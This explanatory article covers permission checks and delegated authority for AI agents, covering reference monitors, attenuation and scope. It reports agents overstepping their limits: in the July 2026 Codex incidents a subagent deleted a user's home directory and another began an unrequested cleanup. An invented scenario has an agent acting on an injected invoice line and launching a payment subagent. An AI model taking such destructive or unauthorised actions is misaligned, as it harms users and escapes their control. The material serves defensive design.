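# Permission Checks Before AI Agents Act, and Why Another Agent's Suggestion Is Not Permission

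## Permission checks before an agent acts

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. To act, the model writes a structured request known as a tool call, such as the name of a payment function with a supplier and an amount, and an ordinary program carries it out. Many tool calls only read a file or search a page. Others are consequential actions, which change something outside the agent's workspace and may be hard to undo, such as making a payment or deleting a folder. A permission check is a step in the surrounding software that holds back a consequential action until a program or a person confirms that someone entitled to permit it has done so. Engineers have built such checks for human users and ordinary programs for half a century. Agents make the job harder because the user states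 a goal and the model picks the steps, so nobody writes down in advance what the agent will do.

### The July 2026 deletions

On 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the technology investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents, settings and projects. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what happens to permission limits in teams of agents, reports that he had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory, and that a subagent (a second agent Codex had started for part of the work) issued a delete command that covered most of the home directory. In Shumer's own account, recorded in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 1671*, the subagent made a mistake with the value of `$HOME`, the variable that stores the home directory's path. It then ran `rm -rf`, which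 deletes a folder and everything in it without asking, on the whole home directory, and Shumer stopped it too late.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, gave OpenAI's explanation in a post that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when the user had turned on full access mode and was running Codex without its sandbox, which confines the agent to certain folders, and without auto-review, in which another agent checks risky steps. The model would try to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary directory and then delete the user's real home directory by mistake. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI also said this should not happen even in unprotected mode and promised more safeguards. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted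 User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported a patch on 20 August.

Xu and colleagues write that OpenAI traced the loss to full filesystem access "that the user's request had never authorized". Sottiaux's post concerns settings and a mistaken path, so the judgement about authorisation seems to be Xu and colleagues' own. That judgement seems fair, but it depends on what switching on full access means. If it gives the agent permission to delete anything, then Shumer permitted the loss of his files. If it only removes a technical restriction, the agent's permission still came from the request he typed, which concerned one directory. OpenAI's remark that the model should not behave this way even in full access mode fits the second reading.

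Other users had similar trouble. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a separate case in which, according to the developer Joey Kudish, the model finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he had never requested and gave a subagent the wrong path. The problem also affects other companies' agents. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a session log in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran a deletion command that listed three project folders and, by accident, the shorthand for the entire home directory. None of these accounts involves an attacker.

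### Who is acting, what it can do, what it may do

People often confuse who is acting, what the agent can technically do, and what it may do. Its technical abilities depend on its tools, passwords and settings. Its permissions depend on its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it may follow. An agent can also be the principal of its subagents, within the limits of what its own principal granted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the same distinctions: authentication establishes identity, the list of available tools shows what an agent can invoke, and authorisation governs what it may invoke.

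On a developer's laptop, all three tend to become one. Docker sells software for isolating programs, and its series *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a coding agent as inheriting the user's command line, with the user's full powers and no identity of its own. The operating system then cannot distinguish a deletion the developer wanted from one that only the agent chose. On company servers, the usual confusion is between identity and permission. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) cites a flaw in a Microsoft Azure server that gives agents access to tools. An attacker with a valid credential exploited the flaw. The server could identify whose credential it was, but no policy governed what the holder could do next.

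In an invented example, Mara, a finance manager, lets an accounts agent pay suppliers on a list, up to 5,000 euros per invoice and 20,000 a week, until Friday at 17:00. Anything larger needs her approval. This permission is a grant, a recorded act by which someone entitled to do so permits a named agent to take specified actions. The agent's bank credential would technically let it pay 50,000 euros. Then a separate reconciliation agent writes to the accounts agent: "Invoice 4471, 18,400 euros, is verified. Release it."

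The bank would accept the credential and process the payment, but Mara's standing permission only covers payments up to 5,000. Invoice 4471 is well within the range of payments that the agent can make but may not make on its own, and the message changes neither the credential nor her permission.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the accounts agent acts on the message. Its model writes a tool call naming the payment function, the supplier, the invoice and the sum, but no money has moved yet. A permission check is possible only because there is a gap between the tool call and its execution. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime (the program that runs the model and its tools) designed around this gap. The model proposes an action, and the host application must authorise it before it is executed. The paper claims that this makes permissions explicit and open to inspection,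 but it does not claim a formal guarantee of safety.

The runtime catches the call at an enforcement point, the place in the software where it can still stop the action, and passes it to a function that makes the policy decision. Uchibeke sets out one such function in detail, under the name Open Agent Passport. Its inputs are the tool call with its context, a signed "passport" that lists the agent's capabilities and limits, and a pack of rules for that type of action. Its outputs are a decision and a signed log entry. It works through the tests in a fixed order:

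1. Deny if the passport is not active.
2. Deny if the passport does not list this capability.
3. Deny if no rule pack exists for the capability.
4. Deny if the verification behind the passport falls short of the pack's minimum. The levels run from an agent's own word up to government identity papers and financial records.
5. Deny if any prohibition in the pack applies, such as an amount above the limit per transaction.
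6. Escalate to a person if the passport requires approval.
7. Otherwise allow.

When a call is denied, the tool does not run, and the agent receives a reason code it can use to tell the user why, for instance that the recipient is not on the list. The call is also denied if the checking service is down, unless the operator has configured it otherwise. As of March 2026, escalation was in the specification but not yet in Uchibeke's reference implementation.

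Xu and colleagues reach the same three outcomes by a small piece of arithmetic. Their monitor gives each call two scores from 0 to 2. The score for scope is 0 if the call's inputs match what the rule covers, 1 if the match is uncertain and 2 if they fall outside. The score for stage is 0 if the user's original request is enough on its own, 1 if the action must wait for a later approval, and 2 if nothing can permit it within this request. The higher score decides:

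verdict = max(scope score, stage score), where 0 = allow, 1 = ask, 2 = deny

A call that fits its scope must still wait for a person's approval if the rule requires it. An approval rule does not permit a call whose inputs fall outside the scope.

Invoice 4471 is awkward for both designs because Mara wants large payments sent to her for a decision. If the limit in Uchibeke's scheme is 5,000 euros, the function denies the call at the prohibitions, before it reaches the approval test. If the builder raises the limit and turns on the approval requirement, a 300-euro invoice also has to wait for Mara. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one rule per tool, which forces much the same choice unless the builder splits the payment tool into one for small invoices and another for large ones. The weekly ceiling adds a further complication, because whether the agent may pay 4,000 euros on Wednesday depends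 on what it paid on Monday, and Uchibeke's function can check that total only if the runtime supplies it in the call's context.

Uchibeke reports that such a check took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 measurements. In a live test, attackers competed for a $5,000 bounty. Under a permissive policy, they persuaded the model to do what they wanted 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts. Uchibeke works for APort Technologies, which has a commercial interest in the result, but the result is plausible. A fixed rule that forbids an action should stop it however persuasive the attacker is, provided that the call passes through the check. The 879 failures are therefore evidence that the enforcement held, but not that the rules would have allowed legitimate payments.

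### Where agent frameworks put the check

Most frameworks offer a hook, a point at which the framework pauses and lets an outside function run. Uchibeke lists the hooks to which the Open Agent Passport connected in March 2026:

| Framework | What it is | Hook | Status of the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | agent framework | `before_tool_call` plugin | production |
| Cursor | code editor with an agent | `beforeShellExecution` | production |
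| Claude Code | coding agent | `PreToolUse` hook | production |
| LangChain | library for building agents | `on_tool_start` callback | production |
| CrewAI | library for teams of agents | `@before_tool_call` decorator | production |
| n8n | workflow automation tool | custom node | beta |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | protocol for messages between agents | `Message.metadata` extension | proposed |

In each working integration, the tool waits for the decision before it runs. Because the framework runs the hook, an attacker can't get past it just by persuading the model to request a forbidden payment. The Agent2Agent protocol is the least settled entry. As Uchibeke points out, its guide for companies requires agents to enforce authorisation before sensitive actions, but it doesn't specify how.

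OpenAI's developer documentation describes an Auto preset in which Codex reads files, edits them and runs commands inside the working directory without asking, but asks before it edits anything outside that directory or runs a command that needs the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Full Access mode as removing that friction at the expense of oversight. On Sottiaux's account, then, Codex had an enforcement point in roughly the right place, but the user had switched it off in most of the July deletions.

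A hook in the right place can still receive too little information. One that fires before a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) gets the command as text. If an agent has redefined `$HOME` and then asks to delete `$HOME`, the text contains no path, so the checking function has to work out which folder the command would delete. Uchibeke cites a related warning from the chipmaker NVIDIA that once an application hands control to another process, it can no longer monitor what that process does. Some designs therefore check at a lower level of the system. Zhou and Zhang describe one, ZTAC, that identifies the actual target, bases its decision on that target, and then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object.

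### The older principles

The hook with its decision function is a reference monitor for tool calls, an idea James Anderson described in 1972 in a planning study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor stands between programs and the data they try to access, and checks every attempt against a record of who may do what. Anderson required that it be tamper-proof, that no access bypass it, and that it be small enough for people to test and analyse completely. Uchibeke's paper includes a short proof that no call can run without an "allow", but the proof assumes that the framework always invokes the hook. This is Anderson's second requirement, and an engineer would have to establish that each framework meets it.

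In their 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the name "complete mediation" to the requirement that a system check every access to every object. Zhou and Zhang explain that agents make this requirement harder to meet because a single action may set off effects in other tools, delegated agents and outside services, so a check on the first call may miss most of what follows.

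Saltzer and Schroeder also asked that every program run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires, which is the principle of least privilege. A credential good for 50,000 euros violates this principle when the agent holding it has a 5,000-euro limit. Mara could ask the bank for a credential with a lower limit, but it would still have to exceed 5,000 euros if the same agent is to pay the larger invoices she approves. The agent would therefore still be able to make some payments without permission, and the check would have to stop them. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent's job doesn't require a fixed set of privileges, because the agent may choose between several plans that need different access.

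Another rule from the same 1975 paper, which bears directly on the July deletions, is that access should be forbidden unless someone has permitted it. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation of GPT-5.6 Sol attributes the model's oversteps partly to the opposite habit of treating an action as permitted unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously ruled it out. A check outside the model can deny actions by default even if the model has this habit.

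### What the check has to establish

For invoice 4471, and for any other consequential action, that leaves four questions to settle before the tool runs.

- **Is there a grant?** Someone entitled to permit the payment must have done so. Mara has made a grant to the accounts agent, and the reconciliation agent's message is a different thing from it.
- **Does the grant cover this action?** It has to fit this supplier, this invoice and this amount. At 18,400 euros the payment is outside Mara's standing limit and needs her approval.
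- **Are its duties met?** A grant may come with obligations, such as a record to keep or a person to notify, and some of them fall due before the money moves.
- **Does it still hold?** Mara's grant lapses on Friday at 17:00, she may withdraw it sooner, and earlier payments may already have used up the week's 20,000 euros.

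## Authority: who can grant it and how it is passed on

A checking program can only establish whether a grant exists if grants have a definite form. At a minimum, a grant needs five parts: an issuer, a recipient, the permitted actions, their targets and a lifetime. Written out that way, Mara's standing grant to the accounts agent looks like this:

| Part | Mara's grant |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Mara, finance manager |
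| Recipient | the accounts agent |
| Permitted action | pay an invoice, up to 5,000 euros each and 20,000 a week |
| Targets | suppliers on the approved list |
| Lifetime | until Friday at 17:00, unless Mara withdraws it sooner |

*Provable Authority* (2026), which describes a protocol called ChainIT, gives nearly the same example. An employee named Jane delegates invoice payments to an agent. The record identifies her as the person granting the authority and sets the vendors, the currency, the limits and the thresholds above which the system requires a biometric check. It also forbids the agent to delegate further, which Mara's grant does not address. When the agent proposes a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, Jane can approve it personally, but her approval does not change the standing delegation, and the same limits apply to the next proposal. Likewise, if Mara approves invoice 4471, she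 issues a second grant, for one payment of 18,400 euros, and next month's invoice for the same amount needs another.

The issuer must also hold the authority she grants. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu trace a person's authority to a role, a contract, a legal instrument or a legally recognised relationship. "No automated system generates authority of its own", they write. Mara's authority comes from her job. If the company lets her permit payments of up to 25,000 euros, a grant from her for 40,000 would be invalid, even with all five parts and a genuine signature.

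Few people write their instructions this way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, gives "triage these tickets" as a typical request, which states a goal and leaves the model to infer the operations. The review proposes that a system turn such requests into an "authorization envelope", a record that limits the operations, objects, recipients, time window and number of onward delegations.

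### What falls short of a grant

A valid credential shows that the holder has something the service accepts. Surapani and colleagues point out that anyone who has a plain API key (a secret string that a program sends with each request) can use it, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. OAuth, the usual standard for letting an application act for a user at another service, does better because its tokens carry scopes, which limit the kinds of action allowed. But a scope such as `email.send` does not specify the recipient, the content or the task. Some newer tokens work only for a program that holds a matching secret key. This prevents a thief from using a stolen token without the key, but the rightful holder can still use the token for something nobody permitted.

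Verifying someone's identity also doesn't establish what they may permit, as the Azure flaw showed. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, can confirm that a user is Mara, but the bank still has to look up what she may permit.

The reconciliation agent's message about invoice 4471 may also be true. The goods may have arrived, the price may match the order and the supplier may be honest, but none of this expands Mara's grant. Bucci and Lu observe that a system can do its task accurately and still exceed its authority. A later section discusses whether another agent's recommendation should ever count as permission.

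A checker cannot determine whether a tool call is authorized just by reading it more closely. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete a particular file. The same instruction can start a legitimate cleanup or destroy someone's data, depending on who gave it and what task the agent was doing. A rule based only on the wording would therefore either block the cleanup or allow the destruction.

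### Hardy's compiler

The standard example of misdirected authority comes from Hardy, who tells a "nearly true" story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

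Tymshare's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The compiler had the licence, so the operating system opened it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse every file in SYSX, because someone with proper access might want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct until someone later added the licence. The rules for opening a file also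 kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who had started it and the licence. It should have used the user's authority to write the debugging output and the licence to write the statistics, but a request to open a file had no field for stating which authority to use. Either source was enough to open a file, and the licence allowed the compiler to open BILL. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used its real authority for someone who was not entitled to what he asked for.

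Tymshare first let the compiler "switch hats", meaning choose between its own authority and the user's. It could then request BILL on the user's authority, and the request would properly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and there were kinds of authority other than access to files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each identify a file and permit the holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a user who may not write to BILL has no such capability to give. Hardy had an interest in this remedy because his employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system on capabilities, but his diagnosis holds even if one rejects the remedy.

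### From reading invoices to paying one

An agent can end up in the compiler's position without anyone forging or stealing anything. Suppose Mara asks the reconciliation agent to match this month's invoices against the delivery notes, which only requires reading them.

1. The agent opens the invoices. One, for 3,900 euros, contains the line "Overdue. Settle today to avoid suspension of service."
2. The model adds settling the invoice to its plan. An attacker may have planted the line, or the supplier's billing software may print it on every late invoice.
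3. The reconciliation agent has no payment tool, so it starts a subagent that has one and writes to it: "Pay invoice 4502, 3,900 euros, due today." The message omits that Mara asked only for matching.
4. The subagent has a payment credential because whoever configured the system gave the same one to every subagent.
5. The subagent writes a tool call with the supplier, the invoice and the sum.
6. The bank checks the credential, finds it valid and pays.

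The credential corresponds to the compiler's licence, and the invoice number to the file name. A check on amounts and suppliers might not stop the payment, since 3,900 euros is below Mara's usual limit and the supplier may well be on her list. But her standing grant is to the accounts agent, and Monday's task did not permit anyone to make a payment.

Surapani and colleagues describe the loss of information at step 3 as a general problem. Each handover can shorten or drop the context, until a subagent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running program but not the user. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the same step as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which an agent that lacks a permission sets up and launches another agent to take the action for it. This can happen only in systems that let agents start other agents. Removing that ability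 would prevent it entirely, but many builders want the ability for good reasons, such as dividing up a long task.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined three popular agent frameworks and found no built-in limit on the authority that an agent passes to a subagent. They tested LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. They acknowledge that none of the three claims to be an authorisation system. They also read the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP ties each token to one server, which limits the damage a token can do, but it has no rule that authority must narrow when one agent hands work to another. Deployed systems can fall well short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*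 (2026), which examined 7,973 live servers and found that over 40% offered tools with no authentication.

### Authority to cause

A person can have the authority to request an action without having the power to carry it out. A bank customer who orders a transfer cannot change the bank's ledger or send instructions to other banks. The bank has those powers and rightly uses them because the customer asked. Requiring requesters to be able to carry out the action directly, as a way to stop confused deputies, would have saved Tymshare's billing records, but it would also prevent banks from making transfers for their customers.

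Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, handles this with the idea of authority to cause. He writes a privilege as a pair (o, r), an operation and the resource it acts on. A principal who makes a request selects some of their own privileges to go with it, and that selection, C₀, is the request's origin authority. It can include things that the principal may cause someone else to do. This separates three situations:

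- When the compiler writes its own statistics file, it is acting on its own account, and the user's authority is irrelevant.
- When a payment service moves money for a customer who was entitled to cause the payment, C₀ covers the transfer, although the customer has none of the service's banking powers.
- When the compiler overwrites BILL because a user named it, and that user was not entitled to cause the change, the compiler is a confused deputy.

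A confused deputy carries out (o, r) because of a request for which C₀ does not contain (o, r). Gallo calls the safe condition origin-bounded authority. It requires that every privilege used at any later step was already in C₀.

Mara's matching task carries C₀ = {(read, invoices), (read, delivery notes)}. Paying invoice 4502 is outside that set, so the payment fails the test. Gallo's initial definition of the confused deputy tests whether the user holds the privilege at all, and Mara does, since she could have ordered the payment. His September follow-up, *Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026), tests only whether the request carried the privilege, so it also catches the use of powers that the user has but left out of the task. This seems the better test, because a manager who asks for a report has not ordered a payment, even if she has the authority to order one.

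Gallo also proves that a common kind of check cannot prevent confused deputies. Suppose a payment service has its own banking powers, as it must, and its check depends only on those powers. One customer is entitled to make a certain payment. Another person, who isn't, requests the same payment. The service's powers are the same in both cases, so the check must approve both requests or refuse both. Approving both makes the service a confused deputy, and refusing both prevents the entitled customer from paying. The check therefore needs information about which request caused the action. Gallo notes that ordinary fixes, such as single-use numbers and tokens tied to a particular request, work by supplying that information.

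The proof is short, and most of the difficulty is in obtaining this information reliably. Gallo concedes that a misled program could treat an action someone requested as its own housekeeping, in which case C₀ would not restrict the action. He leaves that problem to whoever builds the enforcement. The problem is harder to solve with a language model than with a compiler. Siu and colleagues define a function that identifies which inputs contained the instructions the agent followed. They present it as a theoretical requirement, because a system would have to infer the answer from the workings of a neural network and because a perfect version may not exist. Gallo's September paper describes an open-source implementation, PIC-X, that links each step to a signed record of the step before. But PIC-X does not observe the handover, so any approved program that obtains the token and meets its conditions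 can continue the chain.

A builder can avoid some of this by withholding payment credentials from the model and any subagents throughout a reading task. It then matters much less which invoice text prompted the model to try to pay.

### Passing authority on

Delegation means passing some of one's own authority to another agent. Attenuation is the rule that delegated authority may stay the same or shrink at each step but never grow. If Cᵢ is the set of privileges at step i, then

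Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

Over a chain of n steps, the rule gives Cₙ ⊆ Cₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ C₀. A privilege that was missing at the start, or that an agent dropped, can't appear further down the chain.

Now suppose that the accounts agent brings in the reconciliation agent to check some invoices, and passes on only the right to read them.

| Privilege | Mara's own authority | Her grant to the accounts agent (C₀) | Passed to the reconciliation agent (C₁) |
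|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | yes | yes | yes |
| Pay a listed supplier up to 5,000 euros | yes | yes | no |
| Pay a listed supplier 5,000 to 25,000 euros | yes | no | no |
| Pay anyone more than 25,000 euros | no | no | no |

The reconciliation agent then writes that invoice 4471 should be paid. If the accounts agent treats the message as an order, the payment must rely on the reconciliation agent's authority, and C₁ includes no payments. If it treats the message as information and acts on Mara's grant, C₀ applies, which allows payments only up to 5,000 euros. An invoice for 18,400 euros can't be paid in either case. An invoice for 3,000 euros could be paid, but only under Mara's grant and subject to all her conditions.

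The rule covers every part of the grant. The accounts agent could give a subagent authority over three suppliers from Mara's list, with a limit of 2,000 euros per invoice and a deadline of Wednesday noon. It could not add a supplier or extend the deadline to Saturday.

Limits on running totals are harder to enforce when an agent delegates to several others. If the accounts agent starts four subagents and gives each of them the full 20,000 euros a week, each grant is within Mara's, but together the subagents could pay out 80,000 euros a week. Bucci and Lu warn in general terms that the combined scope of successive delegates can exceed the original grant. Gallo's model covers a single line of steps and leaves branching for later work. A system that allows branching therefore needs either a shared counter or a rule that splits the budget, such as 5,000 euros a week for each subagent.

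A holder who can narrow a grant may still lack the issuer's permission to pass it on. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) makes this objection to capability systems, in which a holder can create a weaker copy of a grant for a subagent without asking anyone. A company that shares data with a business partner may want a say in whether the partner's agents hand the data on. The paper proposes that the owner set a ceiling for subagents in advance, using an ordered list of rights: reading descriptions of the data, reading certain fields, and reading the whole document. In its example, an agent that may read certain fields for customs clearance may want help from a subagent. The paper presents the design as untested and notes that the ceiling restricts what the subagent can obtain from the system but not what it can learn from its parent agent.

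*Delegation as Data*, a 2026 post about a working demonstration, shows how an ordinary policy engine can apply the rule. Before an agent in the OpenClaw framework starts a subagent, it creates a delegation record with the permitted actions, an expiry time and any restrictions on file paths or commands. Nothing in the subagent's prompt can change this record. Whenever the subagent attempts an action, the enforcement point looks up the record, rejects the call if the record has expired, and confirms that the record includes the action. It then passes the details to the policy engine, which evaluates rules written in a language called Cedar. The rules treat subagents as a separate kind of principal, so a subagent doesn't inherit its parent's powers by accident.

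With this in place, the payment of invoice 4502 would have failed when the reconciliation agent tried to hand over the work, because that agent had no payment authority to put in the record. However, the parent agent decides how much of its authority to delegate, and the demonstration does not check whether it should delegate any. For example, an accounts agent could give a formatting subagent the right to pay suppliers without breaking any of the demonstration's rules.

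In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) model delegation on a contract, which can include conditions as well as a list of actions. The system checks conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware" whenever the agent makes a request. They also require an agent to act under its own identity and only on a user's delegation. Their design adds these delegation relations to an organisation's existing access rules, so an employee's assistant can start with the employee's viewing permissions without anyone rewriting the rules.

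### What existing mechanisms prove

When agents run on different machines, or in different companies, each recipient needs evidence of authority that it can verify. In 1993 Martín Abadi, Michael Burrows, Butler Lampson and Gordon Plotkin published a logic for reasoning about such evidence. Its central relation is "speaks for", written A ⇒ B. If A speaks for B, the system may treat any statement by A as a statement by B:

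if A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s

A cryptographic key can speak for a user, so a service can treat a signed request as the user's own. The logic also distinguishes an agent that merely quotes Mara, as any program can, from one that acts for her, which requires her delegation. A proof in this logic connects a request to a principal the service has agreed to trust, but it doesn't by itself limit the delegation. If the accounts agent spoke for Mara without restriction, it could approve payment of invoice 4471 in her name. The logic can limit this with roles, such as "Mara as payer of small invoices", but someone has to define them and decide what each may do.

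Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, build attenuation into the token. The issuing service starts with a secret key k and computes a keyed hash, a short code that nobody can produce without the key. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction, or caveat, and the old code becomes the key for the new one:

t₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)
tᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(tᵢ, caveatᵢ₊₁)

The holder passes on the new code and keeps the old one. A recipient can add further caveats but can't remove one, because that would require the earlier code. The service knows k, so it can recompute the whole chain and check every caveat. A valid macaroon therefore proves that the authority started with the service and that nobody has widened it since. Gallo points out that a macaroon still works for whoever holds it, even in an unrelated task, unless a caveat ties it to the request. Surapani and colleagues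 note that caveats help only if the service that verifies them can interpret them. For example, a server with no definition of "small" can't enforce "small invoices only".

In OAuth token exchange, published as RFC 8693 in 2020, a program presents the user's token to a central server and receives a new one for the next service. The new token can name the user, the program now acting for them, and any programs that acted earlier. Such a token shows that a trusted server issued it and recorded who was acting for whom. Under the standard, services should base access decisions on the current actor and treat the earlier ones as information only, so a full record of the chain doesn't mean that anyone checked it. Whether the new token grants less access than the old one depends on how the operator sets up the server. Ibrahim and Li add that a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it,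 whereas an agent can come up with actions that nobody listed beforehand.

In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect to AI agents, with a delegation token that links a particular user to a particular agent. According to Surapani and colleagues, South's group also argues that a system should translate permissions given in ordinary language into access settings that people can review. A valid delegation token shows that the user delegated to the agent within stated limits, but not that those limits match what the user had in mind, so the people reviewing the settings have to catch any mistake in the translation.

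Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine standards against eight requirements. The table gives their verdicts for five of the standards on four of the requirements. They based the verdicts on their own reading of the specifications and invite others to dispute it. DPoP ties a token to a key that the token's holder controls, and SPIFFE gives programs verifiable identities.

| Standard | Traces authority to a person's grant | Lets authority only narrow | Ties the token to its holder | Supports withdrawal |
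|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.1 | partly | partly | no | partly |
| Token exchange | yes | partly | no | no |
| Macaroons | yes | yes | partly | partly |
| DPoP | no | no | yes | no |
| SPIFFE | partly | no | yes | partly |

### A test of attenuation

No single standard met all of Dantuluri and Sundi's requirements, so they combined several of the ideas in a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and their tools. When an agent hands over work, it exchanges its token at the broker for a narrower, short-lived one that only the receiving program can use. Each tool call also goes through the broker, which checks the token without consulting a model and records the chain of delegation.

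To measure the effect, they built a synthetic environment with 8,100 combinations of tool and resource and generated 2,000 random delegation scenarios. In each, they assumed that an attacker fully controlled a subagent, and counted the combinations that subagent could reach. When the parent passed down one broad credential unchanged, the subagent could reach all 8,100, but with the broker it could reach a mean of 1.5. The broker also withstood eleven attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds. In one further test, as they expected, an attacker who could present the victim program's identity was able to use its stolen token.

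Both authors work at VotalAI, which sells a product, LLM Shield, based on the same principles. They have not released the broker's code, and they ran the test without a live model. The result is still easy to believe because it follows almost entirely from the set-up: a subagent can reach whatever its credential covers, whether that is everything or only the assigned task. The figure of 1.5 is therefore the average size of the tasks they generated. They play down the ratio and stress that the subagent's reach under the broker stays the same however large the environment grows. This finding is more useful and should hold for any system that enforces attenuation and issues grants of the right size.

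The test does not show how often a grant that small would block legitimate work, since a real agent may find halfway through a job that it needs a third action. It also doesn't cover parent agents that delegate too much, which a later section discusses using measurements from live models. The broker also can't prevent misuse within the grant. If Mara's accounts agent lets a subagent pay listed suppliers up to 2,000 euros, an attacker who controls the subagent can still have it pay a listed supplier 1,900 euros for goods that never arrived.

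## Scope: which actions a grant covers

A system can enforce a narrow grant only if it can determine whether the grant covers each tool call. The set of actions a grant covers is its scope, which has several dimensions. The table shows these dimensions for Mara's accounts agent. In this example, her grant also lets the agent email each supplier a confirmation of that supplier's payments, and she has separately approved one payment of 18,400 euros for invoice 4471.

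| Dimension | Just inside | Just outside |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | paying a listed supplier's invoice | changing the bank details on that supplier's record |
| Target | paying Brandt Paper, which is on the list | paying its sister company, Brandt Packaging, which is not |
| Amount | a payment of 5,000 euros | a payment of 5,000.01 euros |
| Audience | emailing Brandt Paper a confirmation of its payment | copying a competing supplier into the same email |
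| Time | paying on Friday at 16:59 | paying on Friday at 17:01 |
| Number of uses | paying invoice 4471 once | paying it again because the bank's confirmation was slow to arrive |

A call must fall within the grant on every dimension. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, likewise counts one grant as narrower than another only if it is no more permissive on any dimension. Permission to pay a single supplier up to 6,000 euros is therefore not narrower than Mara's grant, although it covers far fewer payments. The accounts agent could not pass that permission to a subagent without breaking the rule of attenuation.

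The rule also has to record which combinations of values are permitted. Suppose Mara permits payments of up to 5,000 euros to domestic suppliers and up to 1,000 euros to foreign ones. If a builder stores this as one list of suppliers and one maximum of 5,000 euros, the rule will allow a payment of 5,000 euros to a foreign supplier, which Mara did not permit. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) makes the general point that separate lists for each dimension permit every combination of their entries. The choice of identifier also matters, because if the rule identifies Brandt Paper only by name, an agent can use the right name and still send the money to the wrong bank account.

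### Permitted, prohibited and unspecified actions

Mara has permitted some actions and may have prohibited others, such as changing a supplier's bank details. She has never considered most actions. For example, Brandt Paper might offer a 2% discount to customers who accept its new terms of sale, which the agent could do with a single call. Mara has neither permitted nor prohibited accepting the terms, so that action is unspecified.

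Shajari's design denies any consequential action that the current grant does not explicitly permit. If unspecified actions ran by default, Mara would have to foresee and forbid every harmful one, and any she missed would go ahead. Under Shajari's design, if she forgets to permit an action, the result is a delay. She can still accept the discount this afternoon, but she may not be able to undo an acceptance that binds the company to terms it can't meet.

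Requiring permission by default sometimes delays legitimate steps, and for harmless steps the delay is not justified. An agent that had to ask before opening each file would be little use. Shajari therefore limits the default to consequential actions, but does not treat every lookup as harmless, since a lookup can disclose data or use up resources.

Default denial stops both prohibited and unspecified actions, but the distinction affects what happens next. The agent can ask Mara to approve an unspecified action, and if she agrees, she issues a new grant. A prohibition should hold even where another rule appears to permit the action. In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), the checker tests the declared task's prohibited resources before the rest of the task, and a match overrides every permission.

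### How often agents exceed an unwritten scope

Default denial would matter less if agents reliably inferred the intended scope from a request and kept to it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and rebuilt each as a simulated task. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent to expand the 44 into a set of 286 tasks, called AuthorizationBench.

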